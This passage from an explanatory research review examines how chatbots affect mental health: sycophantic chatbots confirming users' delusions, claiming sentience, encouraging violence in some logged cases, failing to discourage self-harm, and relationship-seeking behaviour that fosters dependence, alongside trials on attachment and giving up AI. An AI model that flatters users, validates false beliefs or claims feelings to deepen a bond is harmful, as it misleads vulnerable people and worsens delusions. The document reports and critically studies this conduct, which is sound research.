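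The ratings are stricter than the definition. To avoid any rating for distorted values, Claude generally has to help users clarify what they think and offer several perspectives without imposing a judgement. But a user who asks whether it was wrong to read a partner's diary may need to hear "yes", and Anthropic's work on sycophancy treats such frankness as a virtue. It is also hard to tell from a transcript whether someone has changed their values after hearing a good argument or has stopped thinking.

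### More common, for uncertain reasons

Moderate and severe ratings became more common in the feedback conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had just released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which may have contributed, but a single release would not fully explain an increase that continued over several months. People were also giving feedback on more conversations about personal subjects. That shift explains only part of the increase, because the rates rose within those subjects too.

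Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have begun leaving feedback. Better software could also have produced the trend by itself. Suppose 5 of every 100 rated conversations are worrying and 50 are complaints about broken code. If the company fixes all the code, those 50 complaints disappear and 5 of the remaining 50 conversations are worrying, so the rate doubles even though nobody's judgement has got worse.

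Anthropic says sycophancy declined from one generation of its models to the next. If so, flattery alone is a poor explanation for the increase. The company instead emphasises the role of users, who ask for verdicts and scripts and usually accept them with little resistance. It concludes that reducing sycophancy is necessary but not enough.

### How a suspicion can grow into a delusion

The most severe distortions of belief involved users who thought that they were prophets or gods, or that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were conspiring against them. Claude told some of these users that their beliefs were "CONFIRMED". In psychiatry, a delusion is a fixed belief that a person keeps despite conflicting evidence. Most mistaken suspicions never become delusions, but researchers have proposed a loop to explain how a chatbot might help turn a suspicion into a delusion.

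The study's grading instructions include an invented user who hears clicking from a smart television and suspects a neighbour of spying through it. The chatbot validates this suspicion by calling it entirely possible and describing signs of spying. The user then looks for signs and is likely to find more, such as a flickering screen or the neighbour standing at a window, and adds them to the story. The chatbot validates the larger story too, partly because its earlier agreement is now part of the text it is continuing. To the user, this looks like a second, independent confirmation. An innocent explanation for the clicking would no longer be enough to end the suspicion, because it now rests on other observations too.

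Sharma and colleagues found a similar sequence in the Claude conversations. Users sought validation, received it and built on it. In most groups of conversations, the potential for distorted beliefs grew as the chat went on, while requests for moral verdicts usually continued at the same level. According to a review, *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2026), people tend to enter the loop by starting with practical tasks, moving on to personal questions and then receiving flattering replies that strengthen a belief they already half hold. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that the user's own vulnerabilities and habits interact with the chatbot's flattery and errors, which would explain why most people who receive flattering replies don't become deluded.

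Making a chatbot truthful would not fully stop it from reinforcing a user's false beliefs. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates a perfectly rational user talking to a flattering chatbot. Restricting the chatbot to facts made delusional spirals less common but did not eliminate them. A flattering chatbot that states only facts can still select which ones to mention, much as the chatbot in Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle misled people using only sequences that fit the rule.

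Long chats give the loop more turns to run. Memory could extend it by carrying the story into the next conversation, so that a new chat is no longer a fresh start, though this is only a plausible guess. Isolation removes the people who might have disagreed. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that coded messages online were guiding him on a mission. After six weeks of treatment he had improved little, and he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. Withdrawal from other people is also a common early sign of psychosis, so his isolation may have both resulted from the illness and made it worse.

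### What the chat logs contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined the chat logs of 19 people who reported, or whose relatives reported, that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Many came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for such users. The logs contained 391,562 messages, most from chats with GPT-4o. A Gemini model labelled the messages for 28 features, such as expressions of romantic interest. Its labels matched the human raters' majority judgement on 78% of a sample.

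Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. About half of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half involved the idea that the AI was sentient. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots attributed grand significance to users or their ideas, and in 21.2% they presented themselves as sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience within its next few messages. Some users devised rituals and wrote passages of text to bring "their" chatbot back in each new conversation.

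Conversations continued, on average, more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, as after other messages. Affectionate talk may keep people chatting, or people who are already absorbed may chat longer and become affectionate. The logs are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

In 82 messages, users expressed violent thoughts about other people. One user wanted to kill employees of an AI company because he believed the company had killed his AI girlfriend. The paper's text gives 17% as the share of such cases in which chatbots encouraged or facilitated violence, but its breakdown gives 33.3% for encouragement and 16.7% for discouragement, so the 17% figure looks like an error.

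These logs show how a spiral unfolds in conversation, which no survey can do. But they can't establish what causes one, because the researchers included only people who had reported harm and whose logs contained delusional material. Many other people may have had equally long and flattering conversations without serious harm.

### Do newer models still feed delusions?

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used logs from 18 of these users to test other models. They selected 589 stretches of conversation, each up to 20 messages long, and had every model write a new reply to each of the user's messages. They gave the model the original conversation up to that point, including the earlier chatbot's replies. Another AI model, GPT-5.1, judged the results.

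The original chatbots had shown delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming to be conscious, in 86.2% of the replies in the relevant stretches. GPT-5.4 did so in 15.6%. Part of this gap exists because the researchers had deliberately chosen stretches in which the original replies were bad. GPT-4o, which had written most of those replies, had a rate of 50.3% when it answered the same messages again, and this is the fairer baseline for judging GPT-5.4. Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 64.1%, and a version of Grok 4.20, at about 70%, both did worse than GPT-4o.

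Replies became worse as the researchers included more of the earlier conversation. Each 100 messages added raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points, even after the researchers accounted for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way. When they added 350 messages, the rate at which the chatbot failed to discourage self-harm after a user had expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A company that tests its chatbot only on short conversations would miss this. However, the test starts with conversations that had already gone wrong with another model, and a better model might have prevented them from getting that far.

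Tests with simulated users avoid that problem because the tested model can shape the whole conversation, but the user is invented. In their survey of such tests, Moore and colleagues report that Yeung and colleagues found that many models confirmed simulated users' delusions, and that Paech scored models on nine kinds of behaviour and found that all the models reinforced delusions. Nicholls and colleagues instead gave models the history of one simulated conversation and coded 200 test cases by hand.

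In JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, Shen and colleagues tested three versions of ChatGPT on prompts with psychotic content. All three often gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate responses, although GPT-5 did better than the free product that most people used. According to Psychiatric News, the researchers concluded that the rates of such responses "would be considered unacceptable in a clinical or public health context". That is a reasonable standard for a product that people in psychosis use, but a poor reply to a test prompt doesn't show how it would have affected a patient.

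### What clinicians have found

Medical records give a better idea of how often chatbots feature in serious illness. Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee examined the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. They classified 28 people, about one in 7,700, as having psychosis linked to chatbot use, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). The chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 64% of these cases and was the subject of the delusions in 21%. In the remaining cases, about four, it had some other role, which could include setting off new symptoms.

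The true number is probably higher, because records mention chatbots only if staff asked about them or the patient brought them up. The study also covered only one medical centre and used a rating system that had not been clinically validated. Of the 28 patients, 61% were in their first episode of psychosis. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, suggests that people at this stage are having confusing experiences and are "hungry for answers", which a chatbot can supply at any hour.

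Twenty-four of the 28 cases appeared after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers point to that model's known sycophancy. The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because more than half of the study period came after the release. At a constant rate, about 16 cases would have appeared in those months anyway, and chatbot use was growing throughout the study period.

Danish researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region, PsyPost reports. They found 38 for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role, according to Moore and colleagues. That rate, about one in 1,400, covers all harm to mental health, not only delusions, so it doesn't conflict with the lower rate in Tennessee.

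*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties who used ChatGPT for his master's thesis and then for advice on self-development. Over eight weeks of intense use, he developed severe mania. He became convinced that he belonged to an international resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs, and he contacted several politicians about them. He voluntarily entered a psychiatric ward and recovered gradually after leaving. Seven months later, he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

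Other patients had more obvious risk factors. PsyPost describes a 26-year-old medical professional who developed a delusion about a dead person's return while using a chatbot. She understood how the technology worked and had never had psychosis, but she took prescribed stimulants and had a family history of mental health problems. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man with drug-induced mania whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice.

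*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports on a 13-year-old girl whose parents found thousands of messages to a chatbot, which had suggested she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever, a racing heart, fluctuating confusion and a week of total insomnia. These symptoms can point to a physical illness, and her doctors investigated extensively for one.

### Cause, trigger or theme?

A chatbot might cause psychosis in someone who would otherwise never have had it, trigger an episode in someone already at risk, worsen an episode that has already begun, or only give the delusions their theme. The evidence is strongest that chatbots worsen existing episodes. This was the chatbot's usual role in the Vanderbilt cases, and it fits both the chat logs and the proposed loop.

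Some patients take only the theme of their delusions from AI. Vanderbilt's researchers found another 28 people with delusions about AI whose records contained no evidence that they had used it. Technology appeared in delusions long before chatbots. Moore and colleagues cite a 1919 account of patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was acting on them, in one case through invisible wires connected to the bed. Without chatbots, some of today's patients would probably have had equally severe delusions about something else.

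Østergaard argues that his case supports the stronger claim that chatbots can lead to severe delusions, because the patient had no personal or family history of mental illness and had not taken drugs. The case is hard to dismiss, but mania often first appears in early adulthood. Mania can also make people write for hours and sleep very little, so some of his intense chatbot use may have been an early symptom. The patient's full recovery doesn't settle the question either, since manic episodes can end and return years later.

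Counting cases won't resolve this without base rates. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* reports that the Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases of delusional spirals by early 2026, and links serious cases to at least 14 deaths. Population studies find that roughly 25 in every 100,000 people develop psychosis for the first time each year. At that rate, about 300,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would develop it each year even if the product had no effect, and many of them would talk to ChatGPT about their delusions. But if ChatGPT raised the risk by 1%, it would cause 3,000 additional cases a year, and case reports could not reveal the increase.

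A better test would compare new cases among heavy users with new cases among similar people who use chatbots little, and record whether the symptoms or the heavy use came first. OpenAI's weekly estimates of users in distress cannot do this because they count people who seem unwell without identifying the cause. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. That could at least show which came first in individual patients.

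One reason to avoid the name "AI psychosis" is that it suggests an answer before anyone has done this work. It is not a formal diagnosis. Psychosis can include hallucinations, disorganised thinking and an inability to cope with daily life, but many reported cases mainly involve delusions, and some patients have mania. Moore and colleagues, whose team includes a psychiatrist, prefer "AI delusions" because it names a symptom and leaves the diagnosis open. The Vanderbilt researchers use "AI psychosis" but restrict it to psychosis linked with chatbot use.

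Journalists often use the term more loosely. *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) applies it to delusional, paranoid and suicidal spirals. But a suicidal person may have no delusions, and needs different care from someone who is delusional.

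## How do people become attached to and dependent on a chatbot?

Many more people grow fond of a chatbot than develop a delusion about one, and some come to feel that they need it. Researchers call these people reliant, attached, dependent or addicted, and often use the words loosely. For example, one study covered by *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, defines addiction partly as excessive attachment. The four words mean different things, so researchers need separate evidence for each.

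### Reliance, attachment, dependence and addiction

Saying that someone relies emotionally on a chatbot is a weaker claim than saying they are attached to it or dependent on it. It means only that they regularly turn to it for comfort, as they might turn to a sister or a long walk, and their chat history is enough to show this.

*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes the four functions of an attachment bond in classic theory. The person wants to stay close to the other, turns to them in distress, draws enough security from them to explore the world, and suffers when separated from them. A survey showing that users like their chatbot and would miss it is evidence of at most two of these functions.

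Emotional dependence means needing an AI for comfort or daily functioning and feeling distressed when it is unavailable. The most direct test would be to take the chatbot away for a while and see how the person copes. Hours of use alone can't show whether someone is dependent. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that two people can use a chatbot equally often, one for casual enjoyment and the other to manage their emotions.

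Addiction requires loss of control, meaning that the person lets the habit crowd out other parts of life or continues despite real harm. To show that someone is addicted to a chatbot, researchers would need evidence that the user has repeatedly tried and failed to stop, and that someone else, such as a teacher or clinician, can confirm the harm.

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that some scales of "AI dependence" may confuse emotional dependence with dependence on a useful tool. One item, quoted in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), asks whether people feel "uneasy, anxious, or upset" when they can't use chatbots. A translator with a deadline might agree just because she needs the chatbot to finish her work. But practical use can also have an emotional side. That study found emotional effects among young adults, even though very few of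 them used chatbots for companionship.

### An early trial of daily use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the first large trial, which came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a format with a type of topic. The formats were text, a neutral voice and a more expressive voice. The topic was either the person's own choice, a daily personal prompt (such as what they were most grateful for) or a daily impersonal one (such as how historical events shaped modern technology).

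People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, socialised less and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use (compulsive use with bad consequences). This held after the researchers accounted for their starting scores.

The researchers did not assign how long each participant used ChatGPT, however. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may talk to ChatGPT for longer and also finish the month lonelier, and researchers cannot correct for that with a questionnaire from the first week. Randomising heavy use would be difficult. Researchers can require a minimum amount of use, but paying people to chat for an hour does not reproduce the situation of someone who can't stop. Few participants were heavy users by ordinary standards, since the average was 5.3 minutes a day and the maximum was under 28.

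The trial also had no comparison group that went without a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the month, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

Among people who spent equal time with the chatbot, those using either voice were less dependent on it than those using text. But people with the expressive voice used it for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text, and longer use was associated with more dependence. The equal-time comparison leaves out any harm a voice causes by prolonging use, so it does not show that voice protects users overall.

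### Liking and wanting

Kirk and colleagues avoided part of this problem by changing how the chatbot behaved. They studied the effect of relationship-seeking, which is behaviour that invites a social bond, such as simulated emotion, self-disclosure and signs of personal interest.

They controlled it with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that pushes a model's internal activity in one direction:

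steered activations = ordinary activations + λ × steering vector

To find the vector, the researchers used thousands of paired replies, one relationship-seeking and one not. They adjusted the vector's numbers until adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. The multiplier λ sets how much of the vector is added or subtracted. At 0 the model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, behaves as usual. At +1 its replies are warm and relationship-seeking, and at −1 they are cold and formal.

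The study used a steering vector to make models friendlier because users can talk a model out of a written instruction, though an instruction would have been simpler. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a chat, models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered models barely changed. Steering models to be more relationship-seeking also made them more sycophantic, so some of the effects below may come from flattery.

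In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each person had one of five settings of λ throughout. Half discussed their own emotional lives and half debated government policy. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered further questions about a month later.

The researchers borrowed a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes that no longer taste good. The table shows how people who used a relationship-seeking model differed from those who used a relationship-avoiding one, on scales from 0 to 100.

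| What participants reported | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| The AI was engaging | +7.4 |
| The AI was likeable | +5.4 |
| The AI was helpful | +0.2 (could be chance) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the difference was only 4 points. Judging by the reported trends, about half of this drop happened because people found the relationship-seeking models less engaging over time, and the other half because they found the cold ones more engaging.

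Kirk and colleagues measured wanting mainly by asking people each week how sad they were that their conversations had finished. This separation distress rose over the month in every group, and it rose faster with relationship-seeking models. Meanwhile, people felt less and less understood, whereas in a growing friendship they would normally feel more understood.

A single question about sadness is a weak measure of wanting. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose a paid activity that 93% of them said they had enjoyed. That could explain why everyone grew sadder, but not the 6-point difference between groups with the same pay. The greater intention to seek AI companionship is closer to the ordinary meaning of "wanting", and it did not appear after a single session.

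The researchers also tried to measure attachment through behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either leave at once or stay, in their own time, to say goodbye to the AI. In the month-long trial, 44% stayed. The odds of staying were twice those in the single-session trial, which implies that roughly 28% stayed in that trial. However, relationship-seeking models did not get significantly more goodbyes overall, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version.

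### The dose, and what people gained from it

Engagement, attachment and the intention to seek AI companionship all peaked at a moderate relationship-seeking setting of 0.5 and were lower at 1. Kirk and colleagues suggest that lavish emotion and claims of lived experience from a machine put people off. A company that wanted people to become attached would therefore do best with restrained friendliness, which is also harder to recognise as a problem. The researchers had an AI grade 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking was increasing. The typical 2025 model behaved like Llama at a setting of 0.28, still below the peak.

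Four weeks of these conversations brought no detectable benefit to mental health or social life. People felt a little better straight after talking to a relationship-seeking model, but this effect shrank over the weeks. Those who discussed their feelings ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. The conversations about feelings seem to have failed to help rather than caused harm, since people who had them did about as well as people in the single-session trial, while the policy group did better. That comparison is weaker because people were not randomly assigned between the two trials. The participants also resembled the general population, so the average could hide a benefit to very lonely people.

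Kirk and colleagues report that 23% of participants showed signs of "dependency formation", meaning that their liking fell while their separation distress rose. This figure should be interpreted cautiously because the classification uses only the direction of each change, so it can include people whose scores barely moved. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the other, a quarter of people would fit the pattern by chance. The comparison between groups is more informative. One more person showed the pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, and one more for every 11 when the relationship-seeking model was combined with emotional conversation.

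A month with relationship-seeking models also made people about 5 points more inclined to think that AI is really conscious, although most still thought it was not.

Compared with the earlier trial, the month-long trial gives much better evidence that a chatbot's manner can cause attachment. It doesn't answer the question about heavy use that Fang and colleagues left open, because all its participants had the same short daily sessions.

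### How a bond begins

Outside research trials, people often start talking to a chatbot because they need help with a task, according to *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026). For example, a worker asks for help with a tense email and complains about the colleague who will receive it. The chatbot responds kindly, and next time the worker brings only the complaint. Shi and colleagues compare this to a friendship at work, which also grows out of shared tasks. They cite an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, which found that many members had not been looking for one. Dana's evening conversations also began with a practical question, about a transfer.

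They argue that each good experience makes the next one more likely, because people learn that the AI can comfort them. Their evidence comes from the trial by Fang and colleagues, which asked participants whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. After 28 days of personal conversations, the preference for AI rose by 11.6% and the preference for humans fell by 10.3%. Impersonal conversations changed neither much. Because the researchers assigned the conversation topics at random, this is firmer evidence than the link with daily time. But it concerns what people said they would prefer, and doesn't show whether they then saw less of their friends.

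*Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which closeness came mainly from feeling understood and validated. This may explain how a bond starts better than how it lasts, because participants in the four-week trial felt less understood as they grew sadder about parting from the chatbot.

The fullest accounts of how such bonds develop come from people in romantic relationships with chatbots. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, interviewed 16 people who had begun such a relationship between the ages of 18 and 25. Some used companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, and others used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Many had started when they were lonely, under pressure from exams or unhappy with a human partner. One woman's relationship began when she told a chatbot she was going to fail mathematics.

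The relationships deepened because the companion was always available and required very little in return. Several participants said they could talk about their problems without burdening anyone. The woman with the mathematics exam began texting her companion every night until she fell asleep, and gave up video games and calls with friends to do it. Another participant invented a pregnancy and shopped for baby clothes with her companion in role-play. Many were ashamed and kept the relationship secret, so nobody could offer them an outside view of it.

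Thirteen of the 16 had conflicts with their companions, often after a software update or a loss of memory changed how the companion behaved. Seven broke up with theirs, and five of those went back. One who returned said that being without him "feels like taking drugs". But some relationships lapsed once the person no longer needed them. A man who had wanted company during his exams lost interest when they ended, and a woman recovering from a break-up deleted the app about two months later, when she was seeing more of her friends.

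Four participants in Chen and Hiniker's study had wondered whether their AI companion might exist beyond the screen, or had come to believe that it did. One expected to wake in his companion's arms after he died. But Chen and Hiniker recruited largely through online communities devoted to AI companions, where people with intense relationships are easier to find.

### When reliance becomes too much

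People rely too much on an AI for factual advice when they accept wrong answers, but comfort can't be checked for correctness. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines emotional overreliance as reliance that becomes compulsive, excludes other people or reduces the user's autonomy. The researchers listed 14 behaviours related to it and, separately, 35 harms, so that they could see how often the two occurred together. They then read 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika.

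They found at least one of the 14 behaviours in 63.2% of the histories and a harm linked to the AI in 10.5%. The first figure greatly overstates the rate of overreliance, because the most common behaviour was treating the AI as a companion with experiences of its own. For example, one user was counted for asking it for a story about its life as a spy. Behaviours closer to the definition of overreliance were rarer. Users depended on the AI for comfort in 16 histories, claimed that it alone could meet their needs in five, and returned to it compulsively in one. Five histories contained 61% of the messages that showed any of the behaviours.

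In 13 histories, users let the AI decide emotionally important questions, such as whether they were "overthinking" a worry about a relationship. They accepted a judgement about their own feelings from the same AI that comforted them, so these cases involve both attachment and psychological authority.

Chat histories may undercount the harms. A history records that someone was upset with their companion, but it usually omits effects outside the chat, such as a missed lecture. Many of the histories were also short. Half of those with usable dates covered no more than a few hours, which is too little time to see dependence develop.

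### Who is most at risk

Several studies associate dependence with anxiety about relationships. Heng and Zhang found more problematic AI use among people who worry about rejection, especially those who tended to see AI as humanlike, according to PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use*. Fang and colleagues found more dependence among people who trusted the chatbot more, and *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) adds that social attraction to the chatbot predicted dependence. A person who trusts the chatbot and craves reassurance is also likely to defer to it.

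Secure relationships may protect people from becoming dependent on a chatbot. Lin and Hou (2026), in *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions*, interviewed seven students and found that the securely attached ones used ChatGPT to supplement the support they already had. Seven students are too few to establish this. Most of the larger studies surveyed people only once, so they can't show, for instance, whether loneliness leads people to a chatbot or results from spending evenings with one.

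Adolescents are the group of greatest concern, but the evidence about them is the weakest. Nguyen and colleagues cite US surveys in which 12% of teenagers used chatbots for emotional support or advice, close to the one in ten for adults, and 16% used them for casual conversation. Chen and Hiniker cite a survey in which about one in five high-school students said that they or someone they knew had had a romantic relationship with an AI. This is a poor measure of how many students have had such a relationship themselves, because a whole class could answer yes on the basis of one well-known case.

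The concern about teenagers is mainly developmental. People's first experiences of love and friendship shape what they expect from both, and a teenager has few other relationships to compare with a companion that never gets bored. Severe cases have added to the concern. In a lawsuit that Nguyen and colleagues describe, the mother of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III alleges that he became deeply attached to a Character.AI persona and withdrew from other activities before he died by suicide. Both large trials enrolled only adults, so neither shows how a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot would affect a 14-year-old.

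### The dispute over addiction

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* that some users are addicted to chatbots. Drawing on users' own reports, they describe addiction to role-playing stories, to a pseudosocial companion and to asking questions. They call the common attraction the "AI genie", because a chatbot grants almost any wish at once and with little effort from the user. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) adds that the design of chatbots could contribute to addiction.

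PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* reports that the symptoms of the chatbot users studied matched criteria for behavioural addiction and included failed attempts to quit. Deleting the app had mixed results, but writing fan fiction or drawing often helped people who were hooked on role-play, the most common type of addiction. Such reports are good evidence that some people feel they have lost control, but not of how many people this happens to or whether a clinician would agree.

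Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their colleagues are more sceptical. Their review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, which Dolan describes, examined 12 studies of social robots and chatbots and concluded that none had demonstrated true attachment or a distinct addiction. They see a wide range of involvement, with no single path from warm feelings to a disorder. The review is limited because the records of its original search did not survive, the 12 studies are not a complete set, and it stops at 2025. It also found only a lack of proof, so better studies could still find addiction in some users.

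Other researchers have become similarly cautious. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a review of research on people who lost an AI companion, finds that the evidence does not establish emotional dependency on a companion as a clinical disorder. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* replaced "pathological" with "problematic" in the name of its measure and warns against reading a score as a diagnosis. Kirk and colleagues note that their strongest dose put people off, whereas a larger dose of a drug usually deepens dependence. They think the more likely problem for most people is that the habit takes up time they could spend on better things.

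As sceptics point out, nobody has yet shown that dependence on a chatbot is a disorder, and the word "addiction" can make an ordinary comfort sound like an illness. But a person who can't stop, and is failing a course because of it, needs help whatever the condition is called. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants skipped classes and stopped studying for exams to talk to her AI companion.

Most of the 16 nevertheless thought the relationship had done them good. One man came to believe that he deserved to be loved. A woman learned to tell a boyfriend she was upset before she exploded at him. The student who had given up calls with her friends later saw the relationship as "a trial run" that gave her the confidence to approach people at college, where she made many friends. She ended it because her companion could talk about films but not watch them with her.

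Benefit and dependence can also occur in the same person. *The User-In-Context Framework* cites a survey by Liu and colleagues in which stronger attachment to a chatbot was associated with both greater well-being and a less clear sense of self. Another of Chen and Hiniker's participants said her companion had taught her to notice her anger and to breathe before acting on it. She also called the relationship "an addiction that keeps me coming back", and found that after so much validation she was worse at comforting other people. When interviewed, she was trying to break away.

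## Does AI use displace human contact?

According to the substitution hypothesis, AI takes the place of other people, so users see them or confide in them less. The student who gave up calls with her friends to text an AI companion fits this description. But she later credited the companion with the confidence to make new friends, which fits the supplement hypothesis, that AI adds to what other people provide. It can also do this by replying at three in the morning when no friend is awake, or by finishing paperwork so that the user is free for dinner with the family.

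If AI substitutes for human contact, people who start using it should have less contact with others, and people who stop should have more. If AI supplements human contact, starting should leave that contact unchanged or increase it, and stopping should leave it unchanged or reduce it.

Loneliness is the gap between the connection people have and the connection they want, so it is a less direct test of whether AI displaces human contact. A chatbot could make someone less lonely even as they see fewer people. It could also raise their expectations of others and so make them lonelier, even if they see just as many people.

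A fall in human contact would not by itself show that AI was responsible. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes research in which Valeria Pfeifer used audio recordings from the daily lives of more than 2,000 people to estimate how much they spoke. The daily average fell by 338 words each year between 2005 and 2019, a total drop of 28% before ChatGPT existed.

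### Two weeks without AI

Zhao and colleagues tested the hypotheses by taking AI away from people who already used it. Their 625 participants used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and 84% used it most often to get things done. AI could still displace their human contact by answering questions they would otherwise have asked somebody. If Dana had discussed her transfer with a colleague instead of her AI assistant, they might have gone on to talk about other things.

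The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites. The table shows how the 14-day group's answers changed over the two weeks compared with the one-day group's, in standard deviations.

| What participants reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 |
| Frequency of in-person interaction | +0.18 |
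| Social support | +0.10 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 (could be chance) |
| Time spent socialising each day | +0.13 (could be chance) |
| Time spent working each day | −0.05 (could be chance) |

The differences in daily social contact grew over the two weeks. People without AI met others more often, and their working hours barely changed. If AI mainly helped people's social lives by saving them time, those without it should have worked longer and seen others less.

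Giving up AI had no detectable effect on people's emotional state or general psychological well-being. But the 14-day group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations, two weeks after the restriction ended and everyone could use AI again.

These effects are small. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.10 standard deviations would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th, and a drop of 0.16 to about the 44th. The researchers had planned the trial to detect effects of 0.3 or more, so its estimates of smaller ones are imprecise. When they asked the 14-day group how their social interactions had changed, about 42% of the answers described an improvement and about 42% little or no change.

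Everyone in the trial had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, and people who depend on it heavily may well have refused. Participants also knew how long they had to go without AI, and those who expected a break from technology to do them good might have reported feeling less lonely because of that expectation. The 14-day group could earn an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for the other group. But if money or expectations had reduced reported loneliness, they should have improved mood too, and mood didn't detectably change.

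Dropout is a more serious problem. By the end of the two weeks, 14% of the 14-day group and 26% of the one-day group had dropped out. By the follow-up, 24% and 34% had. If the people who left the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, the 14-day group would look better by comparison than it should. Adjusting for dropout gave similar results at the end of the restriction, but such adjustments rely on what the researchers knew about the people who left.

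The lasting effect is also hard to explain. At the follow-up, the 14-day group reported using AI less than the other group, but ChatGPT records from the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference. People may have kept up friendships they had revived during the two weeks, or the larger figure may be partly due to chance.

It is also unclear whether participants had been using AI in place of other people. Only 7.7% of the answers about social life mentioned turning to other people for help or company that the participant would have sought from AI, such as asking a relative for a recipe. Slightly more, 9.2%, mentioned having free time or fewer distractions because they spent less time on a device. People who give up social media also tend to spend more time with others offline, so part of the effect may come from spending less time on screens in general.

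### When friends begin to seem like hard work

A chatbot can also affect friendships without reducing the time people spend on them. Ibrahim and colleagues examined this possibility in five studies of personal advice, with 3,075 participants in total.

In the first study, 228 people rated the kinds of support they would value when discussing a personal problem. They wanted care, understanding and validation much more from someone close to them than from an AI, but valued practical advice about equally from both. In the second study, a flattering chatbot made people feel more understood and cared for than a neutral one did, but there was no detectable difference in practical advice.

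In the third study, 592 people named a friend, partner or relative they would normally consult about a problem, then discussed the problem with a flattering or a neutral chatbot. Compared with those who used the neutral chatbot, those who used the flattering one expected to need more effort to make that person understand them (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (by 0.26). The second result may be harmless, since someone who has calmed down may not need to call a friend, though not calling means missing any different view the friend might have offered.

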